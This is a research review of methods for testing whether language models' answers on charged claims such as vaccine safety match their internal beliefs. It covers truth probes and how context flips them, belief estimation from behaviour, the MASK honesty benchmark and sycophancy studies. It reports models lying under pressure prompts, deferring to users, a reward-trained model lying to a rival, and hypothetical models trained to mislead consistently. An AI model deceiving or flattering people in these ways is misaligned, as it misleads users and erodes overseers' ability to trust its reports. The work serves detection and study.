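### Scores that flip with the topic

Lampinen and colleagues tried to fix this by adding questions asked on opposite day to the probe's training set, with the factually correct answers still labelled as true. The resulting direction separated factual from non-factual answers with or without the reversal. But when they replayed their scripted conversations, the margin between factual and non-factual answers turned negative for questions on the topic under discussion. One script was about whether the model was conscious, and in the other the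 assistant made increasingly strange claims about chakras, the energy centres of some spiritual traditions.

The margin for generic questions roughly held, and the model's answers followed the same pattern:

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% (either conversation) |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

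Several variations suggest that the role assigned to the model matters more than exposure to the content. When a script had two copies of a model argue about consciousness, the scores swung back and forth as the model took each side. Science-fiction stories that the user had openly requested changed the scores much less. A conversation that the model took part in had about the same effect as a replayed script. The margin recovered only partly after an extra exchange in which the assistant criticised its earlier claims about chakras. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma changed less than the 27-billion one, and the 4-billion version barely changed, so results from small models may understate the problem.

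A probe validated only on neutral facts may therefore be unreliable on charged claims. Even if a tester repeated the validation in the middle of a conversation about vaccines, asking whether sound travels through a vacuum, the probe would pass. It could still classify true vaccine claims as false and false ones as true. In a conversation with a sceptic, the charged claim is always the topic under discussion, so neutral facts test the probe where it is least likely to fail.

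The experiments covered only a few extreme conversations. The right answers about consciousness are also more debatable than the right answers about vaccines. Because the researchers read the activations after the answer had appeared, they couldn't show that the flipped scores caused the flipped answers. The results still show that a probe's scores can flip even when it was trained to withstand reversed instructions.

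One or two sentences of context can move a probe's score. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested probes on answers to school science questions, with and without relevant facts before them. In Llama-2-7B, a logistic regression probe trained without such facts gave the answers an average score of 0.50 on their own, 0.78 after supporting facts and 0.24 after contradicting facts. A sensible reader's confidence would shift in the same way. But when the researchers replaced the relevant facts with random characters, individual scores moved about as much, and unrelated facts had 90% of the effect of relevant ones. Training the probe on examples with context roughly halved the effect of the random characters.

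Schouten and colleagues also found that an instruction-tuned model was more likely than its base version to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflicted with its own assessment. Chat assistants are instruction-tuned, so a user's false premise could raise the probe's score for a related false claim. Adarsh and colleagues found that a model's truth direction rotated more after passages that contradicted what the model had learned than after passages that agreed with what it had learned. A sceptic's argument about vaccines contradicts what the model has learned.

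### When an internal state counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state "belief-like". A state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy.** The readings should be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence.** The readings should fit together. A high score for "The MMR vaccine is safe" requires a low one for its negation, and rephrasing a claim shouldn't change its score.
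- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading should work across subjects, from city locations to vaccine safety.
- **Use.** The model should draw on the state when it produces text. If an intervention marks "umbrellas keep people dry" as false, a model that used to recommend an umbrella in the rain should recommend something else.

Current probes do best on accuracy. Their coherence was poor until researchers started training them on negations. They are only partly uniform, as Ying and colleagues' near-chance results on sycophantic answers showed. Herrmann and Levinstein think "use" is especially hard to test because nobody has a good overall account of how a model turns beliefs into text. An honest system and a deceptive one would both do better with accurate beliefs but would write different things.

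They leave open whether beliefs should stay stable over time, suggesting only that it may be reasonable to expect some of a model's beliefs to survive new information within a conversation. A tester faces the same question when the score for a vaccine claim falls after a user objects. Meeting all four standards in a neutral prompt would support saying that the model believes the claim in that context, but it would not settle what the model believes ten messages later.

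### How much the defence of probes restores

Probes must be reading more than noise. Those trained on statements about numbers also work on statements about Spanish vocabulary, which rules out narrow explanations such as the spelling of city names. The directions that probes find also affect what models do. Adarsh and colleagues could reliably flip outputs by steering along theirs. When Schouten and colleagues pushed Llama-2-13B's representation of a stated fact towards "false", the score of a conclusion that followed from that fact fell by as much as ten points.

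None of this evidence distinguishes truth from common belief, however. A probe that tracked what is commonly believed would transfer just as well from statements about cities to statements about vocabulary, and its direction could steer a model's output just as Marks and Tegmark's direction for probable text did.

Better training data is a stronger defence. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three models, half from the default assistant and half from the same models playing characters such as a flat-earther, a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. They kept only questions that the default assistant answered correctly. A probe could have used the instructions alone to distinguish the two kinds of answer, so the researchers also placed both answers under the character's instructions. Many published probes failed this test. A new linear probe, trained on elementary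 facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions, separated true from false answers best and passed all three tests for properties it might be reading instead of truth.

Sturgeon and colleagues' results also favour probes. Prompts reliably made Llama adopt a historical character, but the probe's scores changed little. The probe could register a larger change, since its scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28 in a version of the model trained to be broadly misaligned. Role-play did have some effect, though. Under the prompts, for all 15 characters, falsehoods the character would have accepted fared better on the probe than matched falsehoods the character would have rejected.

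It isn't clear why these scores stayed stable when those in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments flipped. Sturgeon and colleagues placed the claims in the user's turn, but they report similar results with a scoring method that uses the model's turn. The two studies also used different models, probes and kinds of pressure. Sturgeon and colleagues gave the model a description of a character, while in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations the assistant had already defended a falsehood several times.

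The defence restores a fair amount of confidence in a well-trained probe applied to a short claim, even under a brief character prompt, but much less in one applied to a long conversation about the claim itself. Von Klinski and colleagues' persona tests used single questions, so their probe's success doesn't show that it would work in the chakra conversation.

### Checks for charged claims

Before interpreting a probe's scores on charged claims, a tester can try it on statements where truth and its rivals point in different directions.

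| Check | Example | Reading it helps to exclude | Result if the probe reads truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular falsehood | "Only genetically modified tomatoes contain genes" | Popular belief | Close to 0 |
| Unpopular truth | "Nuclear power causes fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal" | Popular or left-wing belief | Close to 1 |
| Rarely written truth | "4,817 is larger than 4,790" | Common sentences | Close to 1 |
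| Once-accepted falsehood | The claim about the aether | Expert endorsement | No higher than a matched falsehood that experts never accepted |
| Attributed statement | "Dana thinks the MMR vaccine causes autism", followed by the bare claim | A speaker's opinion | The same whatever Dana thinks |
| Reversed instruction | Opposite day | The expected answer | The true answer still scores higher |
| Meaningless context | Random characters before the claim | Sensitivity to any added text | No change |
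| Facts on the topic | "A virus causes measles", in a long conversation about vaccines | Reversal on the topic under discussion | Still close to 1 |

These checks work only if the model knows the answers. If it says in a neutral conversation that only modified tomatoes contain genes, a high score for that claim may accurately reflect a false belief. Popular falsehoods also need careful wording, because a myth and its correction tend to differ in style. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) deals with this by rewriting misconceptions to a fixed pattern of two negations and one hedge. According to its rewriting instructions, it is easy to turn a myth into a true denial by accident, as in "the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon".

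Testing a probe on true statements that are rarely written gives only a rough idea of how much frequency affects its scores. A finer test is to add up the log probabilities the model assigns to each statement's tokens and check whether the total predicts the probe's score among true statements. If it does, the probe's score at least partly reflects likelihood.

Attributed statements need the most care, because "Dana thinks the MMR vaccine causes autism" may be a true report about Dana. The tester should therefore score the bare claim that comes afterwards, in the model's turn. Suppose the probe gives that claim 0.45 when Dana agrees with it and 0.15 when Dana disagrees, a difference of 0.30. Now suppose it gives "7 × 6 = 43" scores of 0.40 and 0.12, a difference of 0.28. A stranger's opinion is no evidence about multiplication, so the probe is responding to Dana's opinion in both cases, and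 the vaccine result is almost no evidence of how the model represents the vaccine claim. Replacing Dana with a government agency tests whether the probe responds to official endorsement, although some of that change may be reasonable in-context updating.

All the checks should use the same format as the charged claims. *Believe It or Not* (2025) planted false facts in models, and probes rated these facts as more "true" in multiple-choice questions than in chat transcripts, possibly because the probes transferred poorly between formats. Telling the model to scrutinise its beliefs lowered the scores of prompted falsehoods more than the scores of falsehoods planted by training, which suggests another test for falsehoods that come from the prompt. If a sceptical conversation raises the score of a vaccine myth and a request for scrutiny brings it back down, the rise was probably a shallow effect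 of the conversation.

The facts on the topic should include some that a sceptic would accept and some they would deny. If the probe's output flips for both kinds, the probe has probably stopped working in that conversation. If it flips only for the denied facts, the pattern matches what Lampinen and colleagues found, and the probe alone can't show whether the model's representation of the facts has changed or the model is only playing a different role.

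## Estimating belief from behaviour when the internals are closed

Outsiders cannot run a truth probe on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not give them access to the activations of their main models. Outside testers see only the text a model returns. To find out whether a model's hedge about vaccines departs from what it believes, they have to estimate the belief from its other answers, any of which could also be misleading.

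One way to estimate a model's beliefs from its behaviour is to ask about the same thing in many different ways and check whether a single belief explains all the answers. Interpretationism, a position in philosophy, defines a system as believing something if we can predict its behaviour well enough by assuming that it holds the belief and acts rationally. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into a measurement without taking a side on what belief is.

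### One number behind sixteen answers

Nine models received 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which some players hide that they are werewolves, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social-science experiment had produced the higher average.

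Each case came with 16 questions. Three asked how likely the outcome was, as a number, on a five-point scale and as a choice between ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve attached a rule to the decision, in three wordings that ought to be equivalent:

- Screen if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Screen, given that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient.
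- Accept a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not.

The bet is profitable on average when 4p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is above 20%. The same calculation applies to the costs. Each wording also had versions with thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has one hidden number, z, which is the model's degree of belief between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no decisions, their formula is:

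logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(z)

Here logit(x) is log[x/(1 − x)], the log odds of a probability. The value of α sets how readily the model says yes to that kind of question, and β sets how sharply the answer depends on the belief. Since β must be positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The model's effective threshold is logit(z) = −α/β, where it is equally likely to say yes or no.

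Suppose the threshold is 20% and β is 2. A model with a belief of one in three then says yes 80% of the time, and one with a belief of 10% says yes about 16% of the time. If β is 6, those figures become 98% and under 1%, so the models come close to following a strict rule.

The researchers fitted the formula on most of the cases. On the rest, they estimated z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the same in reverse. For strong models, the predictions put 80 to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for weak models. Adding a second hidden number per case made almost no difference.

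For the strongest models, predictions stayed accurate for a wording or domain left out of the fitting. Their decisions also contained little information about the truth beyond what z captured. This matters because a model that knew more than its probability answers reflected might have made better decisions than those answers implied.

Testers with a small budget could make a single request for a probability, which in the best models gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of answers. This worked much less well in weak models, which often required a higher probability to take a bet than to follow the equivalent rule. Their answers still tended to rise and fall with z, so they may have had something like a belief without expressing it on a consistent scale.

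A belief can also differ between two runs of the same model. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A single transcript therefore shows only what the model concluded in that run, and a tester comparing audiences needs several complete runs for each audience.

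### How deep a belief goes

The method needs changes to work on charged claims. Cases can be ranked only if the model's beliefs about them differ, but a model that follows the science should assign a probability close to 0 or 1 to every settled claim. A tester could mix in less certain claims, such as the one about the share of strong cyclones, and offer bets that require more confidence. A bet that gains one point if the MMR vaccine does not cause autism, and loses 19 if it does, is worth taking only if the model is more than 95% confident that the vaccine does not cause autism. If a model calls the link "still debated" and then takes that bet, no single belief explains both answers.

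Questions that never mention the claim are even better. Ren and colleagues give the example that a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also send a traveller to Paris when asked for directions to the capital. For the vaccine, a tester could describe 100,000 vaccinated and 100,000 unvaccinated children who are otherwise alike, and ask how many in each group will have autism. A model that rejects the link only when asked about it directly will predict different numbers for the two groups.

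*Believe It or Not*, the study that planted false facts in models, calls this property belief depth. A deep belief carries over to questions several steps away and survives scrutiny. The scrutiny has to be neutral, such as "Check your last answer for errors", because an objection like "I don't think that's right" also tests how easily the model changes its answer under pressure.

### Asking neutrally, then under pressure

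MASK, the honesty benchmark by Ren and colleagues, checks a model's neutral answers against what it writes when the prompt gives it a reason to mislead. The reason might be a job writing press statements for a company with something to hide. For a typical yes-or-no claim, the test runs as follows:

1. Give the model the pressure prompt and save the reply.
2. Ask a direct, neutral question three times. If the answers differ, record "no belief".
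3. Ask two related questions. If those answers don't fit the direct one, record "no belief" again.
4. Have a judge model work out which position each reply takes, and compare them by program. A contradiction counts as a lie.

One example of a direct question in *MASK*, Scale Labs' public leaderboard for the test, is whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. The automated procedure matched human labels in 86.4% of the 150 examples the researchers checked by hand, so small differences between models mean little.

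In early 2025, Ren and colleagues counted lies in 63.0% of examples for Grok 2, 44.5% for GPT-4o and 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No model in their main comparison openly stuck to its belief more than 46% of the time. Some later models do far better on the leaderboard, where the honesty score is the percentage of examples without a lie. In October 2026, scores ranged from the low 40s to about 96%, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 95.3% when it reasoned before answering.

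High scores need some discounting. Evasive replies and replies from a model with no stable belief don't count as lies. According to Scale Labs, these cases make up roughly 25 to 35% of the total, so a model that scores 96% may have stated its belief plainly in only 61 to 71% of examples. Contributors also wrote the pressure prompts to defeat particular models from 2024, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models may resist those prompts but be easier to push in other ways.

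Progress hasn't been steady. Grok's rate of lying rose from 43% in Grok 4 to 49% and 46% in the two modes of Grok 4.1, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*. Later Grok results may not be comparable, because SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* lists the test as "MASK-Rectified", which suggests a revised version. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online digest of an Anthropic system card from April 2026, gives 95.4% honesty for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. But in September Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed system prompts that asked it to assert things it knew to be false.

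MASK's main weakness on charged claims is how it treats hedging. The judge records phrases such as "some people say" as taking no clear position, so the evasive reply about vaccines and autism would probably not change the honesty score. The test also ignores true information that a reply leaves out. A tester who borrows the method should report evasions separately, because evasion is the most likely way for a model to understate what it believes on these subjects.

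### How far an opinion ought to move an answer

MASK avoids prompts that could reasonably change a belief, such as those that mention new evidence. Conversations with real users offer no such protection. An opinion is weak evidence, but it is still evidence, so some movement towards the user can be rational. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, use Bayes' rule to separate rational movement from deference:

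P(X | E) = P(E | X) · P(X) / [P(E | X) · P(X) + P(E | not X) · (1 − P(X))]

X is the claim and E is the evidence. P(X) is the belief before the evidence, and P(X | E) is the belief that should follow from it. The other two terms are the probabilities of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false. The model supplies every number on the right-hand side, so this tests whether its answers are consistent with each other and requires no answer key.

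Suppose a model gives a 2% probability that the MMR vaccine causes autism, and then a user says that it does. Asked separately, the model estimates that 60% of users like this one would say so if the link were real and 30% would say so if it were not. The updated probability should be:

0.6 × 0.02 / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) = 0.012 / 0.306 = 3.9%

Now compare that with what the model actually answers, using invented figures:

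| Opinion in the prompt | Model's answer | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | −3.89 |
| "Dana thinks the vaccine causes autism." | 10% | −2.20 |
| "I think the vaccine causes autism." | 20% | −1.39 |

By the model's own estimates, the opinion justified a move of about 0.7 in log odds. The answer moved by 2.5 when the opinion was the user's and by 1.7 when it was Dana's. So of the excess of about 1.8, about 1.0 is overreaction to anybody's opinion, and the other 0.8 depends on the opinion being the user's.

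Atwell and colleagues also compare the effect of a named third person's opinion with that of the user's, but they apply Bayes' rule to other evidence and add the opinions on top. The models had to forecast how conversations would end and judge whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. In all six models, a user's opinion moved the answer further than the same opinion from a third person. The extra movement was 0.075 for GPT-4o mini, which would turn 50% into 52%, and 0.624 for the small Llama-3.2-3B, which would turn 50% into 65%.

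The Bayesian comparison was fairly crude, however. Before the prompt included any opinion, the models' answers were typically 20 to 45 percentage points away from the value implied by their own estimates. A user's opinion also sometimes moved a model closer to the Bayesian answer, when the model had given the other evidence too little weight, but Atwell and colleagues rightly decline to call this better reasoning. Asking a model how many times out of ten it would call a claim true also gave less consistent results than asking for a probability.

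### The same false claim from different sources

If much of a model's shift towards a user's opinion would happen even if someone else held that opinion, a tendency to please the user can't fully explain the shift. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They took multiple-choice exam questions that a model had answered correctly and added one sentence supporting whichever wrong option another model had rated most plausible.

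The sentence stayed nearly the same but attributed the answer to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook or several independent experts. In another version, the model looked the answer up with a software tool that returned the wrong option. All of these sources shifted the models' answers, and the credible ones had much more effect than the user. However, an unsupported claim had more effect when it came from the user than from a friend or stranger, which agrees with BASIL.

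The models also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as right 90% of the time rather than 50% or 20%. When a user relayed a tool's wrong answer, most models shifted toward that answer nearly as much as when the tool returned it to them directly. When a user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

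Tests that present charged claims only through opinionated users could miss a stronger influence on the model. An official page that treats a link between vaccines and autism as an open question may sway a model more than a parent who distrusts vaccines, and the CDC now publishes such a page.

### When the user won't see the answer

A model might still agree with users because they will read the reply. To test this, Shapira and colleagues kept the user's false claim in the prompt and changed who would see the answer. In one condition, the user would see the answer and could respond. In the other, only an independent grader would see it, and the user could never find it out. Both prompts said that the score depended only on factual correctness.

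A model that ignored these instructions would answer the same way in both conditions, so the researchers asked each model who would receive the reply and whether the user could respond. They also gave it a separate choice between two options, RELAY and SAFE. In one version, RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the reply and nothing otherwise, while SAFE earned 0.4 points either way, so the better choice depended on the audience. These checks confirmed that the models understood who would see the reply and could act on that knowledge.

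The user's false claim pulled the models towards the wrong answer by a similar amount whether the user or only the private grader would see the result. This is evidence against one account of sycophancy, in which a model works out the right answer and then replaces it with one the user will like. If that were happening, the models should give the right answer when the user won't see it.

The result doesn't rule out preference training as a cause. Raters may have rewarded agreement so often that a model now agrees out of habit, whoever is reading. Telling the models that only correctness counted may also have weakened any attempt to please in both conditions. The models answered with a single letter, so they couldn't soften their tone or hedge, which may be where pleasing the reader matters most. The same wrong letter in both conditions also doesn't show that the model came to believe it,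 because the experiment recorded only answers.

A version of this test for politically charged claims would be easy to run. A sceptic could assert that the MMR vaccine causes autism, and the model could write two full replies, one for the sceptic and one for a private grader. If the model hedged only in the reply to the sceptic, that would be good evidence that it was adjusting its answer to the reader.

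### Less sycophancy can mean less learning

In a test where the user's suggested answer was correct in half the questions, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. Opus's lower rate is less favourable than it looks, because Opus resisted good corrections along with bad ones. When a source described as trustworthy made the same suggestions, Opus adopted them only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

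Instructions to be less sycophantic had a similar side effect. Although they mentioned only the user, they also made models less likely to follow trustworthy sources. The declines in sycophancy and in following trustworthy sources were closely correlated (0.87 in the frontier models).

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the two behaviours share an internal mechanism in two small open models, since the method requires access to a model's weights. They identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophantic answers and set them to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of answers that changed after a user pushed back fell from 85% to 49%, while general abilities stayed about the same. Zeroing 1,000 similar weights chosen at random changed nothing.

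The same cut made the model worse at accepting corrections. When Llama had started with a wrong answer and a reliable source gave the right one, the source's effect on the model's answer fell from 6.1 to 2.9 in log odds. The researchers then repeated the search using only examples of reliable sources, with no user opinions, and about a third of the 1,000 weights matched those from the original search. Repeating the original search with fresh examples gave 70 to 85% overlap, so the model's responses to user opinions and to reliable sources depend on only partly the same weights.

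A low sycophancy score on climate or vaccines could mean that the model weighs evidence well or that it hardly responds to anything in the prompt. To tell which, a tester can include questions the model first gets wrong and check whether it accepts a sound correction. This test does not address whether a model is at fault if it updates rationally and then misleads someone.

### A consistently misleading model

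These results concern kidney disease, werewolves and exam questions, so they apply to politically charged science only by analogy. The difference could matter because developers may train a model to sound even-handed on politically divisive subjects, and its answer to a neutral prompt may then already be hedged. Comparing that answer with one given under pressure would show no change, and MASK might record that the model has no belief. Forcing a yes or no would remove the hedge, but the model might still give the answer it learned to give.

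A model could be trained to treat the link between the MMR vaccine and autism as 40% likely in every situation. It would report 40%, accept bets that are favourable at 40% and predict more autism among vaccinated children. A single internal probability would explain all these answers. MASK would find no contradiction, because the model doesn't change its position under pressure. An answer key would show that the model is wrong, but not whether it lacks the right answer or has learned never to give it.

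A model can satisfy Bayes' rule just as easily. The model that moved from 2% to 20% when a user endorsed the link could have done so by estimating that only 5% of such users would endorse it if it weren't real, instead of 30%. The rule would then have given 20%, and the update would have looked rational. The model would only have had to consistently exaggerate how much users know about vaccines.

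## Calculating the gap and ruling out other explanations

A model that misleads everyone in the same way can pass any test based only on its answers, so a tester needs a second measurement to compare them with. For a model with open weights, this is the internal truth score, T. For a closed model, the tester has to use a behavioural estimate of belief instead. Stated endorsement, S, is the probability the reply assigns to the claim, as judged by a panel of readers. Both T and S refer to the true version of a claim, so for a myth the tester scores its correct denial.

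### Three gaps

The level gap covers one claim and one audience:

level gap = T − S

The audience gap compares how far the answer falls with how far the internal score falls when a sceptic replaces a neutral user:

audience gap = (S neutral − S sceptic) − (T neutral − T sceptic)

The charge gap needs no sceptic. It is the extra hedging on a charged claim compared with uncharged claims that have the same internal score:

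charge gap = S uncharged − S charged, where T uncharged = T charged

Suppose the MMR claim and the sugar claim both have an internal score of 0.88, and readers rate the replies at 0.75 and 0.90, respectively. The charge gap is then 0.15.

No published study seems to have calculated an audience gap for charged claims with a checked probe, so the figures for these two models are invented:

| | Model A | Model B |
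|---|---|---|
| Stated endorsement, neutral user | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Stated endorsement, sceptical user | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Internal score, neutral user | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Internal score, sceptical user | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Fall in the answer | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Fall in the internal score | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Audience gap | 0.28 | 0.03 |

Models A and B look identical from their replies alone. Model A's result is consistent with override, because its internal score barely moved while its answer changed. Model B's result is consistent with a change in the representation itself.

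Model B has an audience gap near 0, but so does a model that gives everybody the consensus, whether it resisted the pressure or never registered it. A gap near 0 is therefore not good in itself, and testers should publish both falls as well as the difference between them. A negative gap is also possible, and would mean that the model kept stating the science while its internal score dropped.

Model B's result could also be explained by the probe tracking the answer the prompt called for. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which a model should tell a secret bit (0 or 1) to an ally and the opposite to a rival. On ally trials, the true answer and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those trials cannot distinguish them. One version of Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward, lied to the rival every time. The ally-only probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on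 rival trials, which means its ranking was almost perfectly reversed. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations.

The prompt stated the secret, so the better probe may have read a retained copy of it. That probe also had about twice as many training examples. Even so, a collapsing truth score doesn't show that the model has stopped representing the truth. Before concluding that Model B's representation moves, a tester should add training examples where the prompt calls for a false answer, and label them by what is true. This may not be enough, because Lampinen and colleagues' probe flipped on the topic under discussion even after similar training.

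### Putting the scales on a common footing

Subtracting S from T wrongly treats them as being in the same units. S is a probability that readers assign, and T is only a position on the probe's scale. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that mapping a probe's output to the range from 0 to 1 doesn't make it a calibrated probability. An output of 0.5 could mean that the model is unsure or that the probe can't separate true from false in that region.

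Uncharged claims offer a way round this. The tester scores a few hundred of them in neutral prompts, some well established and some less so, and works out what endorsement normally goes with each internal score. Call that curve g. The audience gap then becomes:

(S neutral − S sceptic) − [g(T neutral) − g(T sceptic)]

Suppose uncharged claims with internal scores of 0.90, 0.86 and 0.61 have average endorsements of 0.92, 0.82 and 0.50. Model A's fall from 0.90 to 0.86 would normally go with a fall of 0.10 in its answer, so its audience gap shrinks from 0.28 to 0.22. Model B's fall from 0.90 to 0.61 would normally go with a fall of 0.42. Its answer fell by less than that, so its gap changes from 0.03 to −0.10. If the curve is flat, the internal score doesn't predict what the model says even on sugar and continental drift, and there is little point in using it on vaccines.

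The internal scale can stretch or shrink when the conversation changes. Adarsh and colleagues measured the separation between true and false completions at the last layer, with and without a supporting passage. On political fact-checks, the passage reduced Mistral's separation to 0.85 times its original size on their measure, while passages that agreed with what Llama had learned increased its separation to 1.34 times. A tester can correct for this by scoring known truths and falsehoods after the same sceptical messages and using those scores to reset 0 and 1.

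Suppose that, in raw units, known falsehoods average −2 and known truths average 2 for the neutral user, but −1.5 and 1.5 for the sceptic. A claim with a raw score of 1.08 in the sceptical conversation then scores 0.77 on the neutral scale and 0.86 on the reset scale. If it started at 0.90, it fell by 0.13 or 0.04, so Model A's audience gap is 0.19 or 0.28. Both figures belong in the results because resetting the scale also hides any general weakening of the truth signal.

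Refitting the whole probe for each audience is riskier. When Jayabahu varied the system prompt of Llama-3.1-8B, a refitted probe scored 0.080 on the same trials where a probe fitted under another prompt and then frozen scored 0.986, though both scored perfectly on ordinary trials. But freezing isn't always safer. On a task where the model had to infer the bit, a frozen probe fell to 0.282 while refitted probes reached 1.000.

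The choice of units can determine whether politics appears to matter. Suppose a sceptic lowers endorsement of a charged claim from 0.80 to 0.60 and of its uncharged partner from 0.95 to 0.88. In probabilities, the charged claim fell almost three times as far, by 0.20 against 0.07. In log odds, the falls are almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.95. Psychologists have had the same problem when studying how repetition makes people rate statements as truer. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, found that repetition usually has more effect on ambiguous statements when the effect is measured in probabilities, but that the effect can be constant across statements on a scale that stretches out the two ends.

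Economists compare changes between groups in a similar way. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, prove that the assumption behind such comparisons survives every order-preserving change of scale only under restrictive conditions. One such condition is that the groups would have had the same distribution of outcomes without the treatment. This is a good reason to choose uncharged partners whose neutral endorsement already matches that of the charged claims. The safest pattern is a fall in the model's stated endorsement while its internal score stays the same or rises, because no order-preserving rescaling can turn a constant or rising score into a falling one. Model A comes close, but its internal score dropped by 0.04, which could matter if the rescaling is steep enough over that range.

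The level gap is the weakest of the three measures because it includes every constant error. Cautious readers or a hesitant model style will lower S for every reply, and a probe trained on easier statements than the ones under test may lower T. A tester can therefore learn very little from a level gap of 0.15 on vaccines without knowing the level gap on sugar. The audience gap cancels errors that are the same for both users. The charge gap compares one endorsement with another and uses T only to match the claims.

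### When probes and answers disagree

Researchers had noticed by 2023 that probes were often more accurate than the models' own answers, and some concluded that the models were lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, sorted the disagreements into three kinds:

- **Confabulation.** Either the answer or the probe is confident, and the other is close to guessing.
- **Heterogeneity.** The answers are better on some questions and the probe is better on others.
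- **Deception.** The probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong.

Only the last would look like a model concealing what it represents as true, and it explained much less of the disagreement than the other two. In a talk on the work, Casper (2023) gave a typical result of about 70% accuracy for the answers and 75% for the probe. When the researchers plotted the answer's confidence against the probe's, the plots were roughly symmetrical. They showed no notable cluster of cases in which the model represented the truth but said something false, although the 5-point gap would seem to suggest one.

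Much of the probe's advantage came from calibration. When the probe gave a probability of 70%, it was right about 70% of the time, which wasn't true of the model's answers. But the probe had trained on many examples of the task, while the model answered with no examples. After the researchers trained the model on the same kind of data, its answers were better than the probe's.

This is a serious warning about level gaps, but it doesn't explain away the audience gap. On Liu and colleagues' map, Model A's reply to the sceptic would probably count as confabulation, since an endorsement of 0.60 is far from confidently wrong. A single reading can't distinguish a deliberate hedge from honest uncertainty. The neutral baseline separates them, because a model that gave the same claim 0.92 a moment earlier had an answer.

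Later tests found larger gaps. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used rankings to avoid subtracting a score on one scale from a score on another. For each of about 1,700 questions on subjects such as authors and spouses, the researchers took every pair of a right and a wrong answer and counted how often a method scored the right one higher. A classifier reading the activations beat every method based on the model's output probabilities, by a relative 40% on average, with 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. On 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

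No user was pushing these models toward wrong answers, so a large gap can exist without sycophancy or politics. The classifier was also trained on about 2,000 questions that the output methods didn't use, so Liu and colleagues' objection may explain part of the difference. For politically charged claims, a tester could rank the answers "no link", "still debated" and "causes autism" once from the activations and once from the output, although rankings don't show how strongly a reply hedges.

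Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, fitted one probe to the right option and compared its choices with the model's. The results for Llama-3.1-8B depended heavily on the subject:

| Questions | Accuracy of the answers | Advantage of the probe | Probe and answer agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 56.7% | +19.6 points | 62.1% |
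| Science and mathematics exams | 54.7% | +0.2 points | 91.1% |
| School science | 85.0% | +0.2 points | 98.0% |
| Biomedical research | 75.7% | 0.0 points | 96.4% |

The top row is some evidence of override on charged claims, because these claims resemble the misconceptions more than the exam questions. The evidence is limited, though, because Liu, Chen and colleagues found that probes trained on TruthfulQA transfer poorly, and such probes may have learned something peculiar to those questions. A fairer test would use a probe trained without any list of popular myths.

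### Errors that look like a gap

A tester with 32 layers, three kinds of probe and two token positions can calculate the gap in 192 ways. If there is no gap and each version has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about ten will show one on average. The usual sign of a false alarm is a gap that appears at one layer but not at its neighbours. *Tacet* (2026) notes that analysts can make this mistake in good faith, by using the data to choose which comparison matters. A better example is *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of whether a model represents a choice before making it. It fixed its predictors and thresholds before the test, ran the test once on 293 pairs, and reported that three of the comparisons failed.

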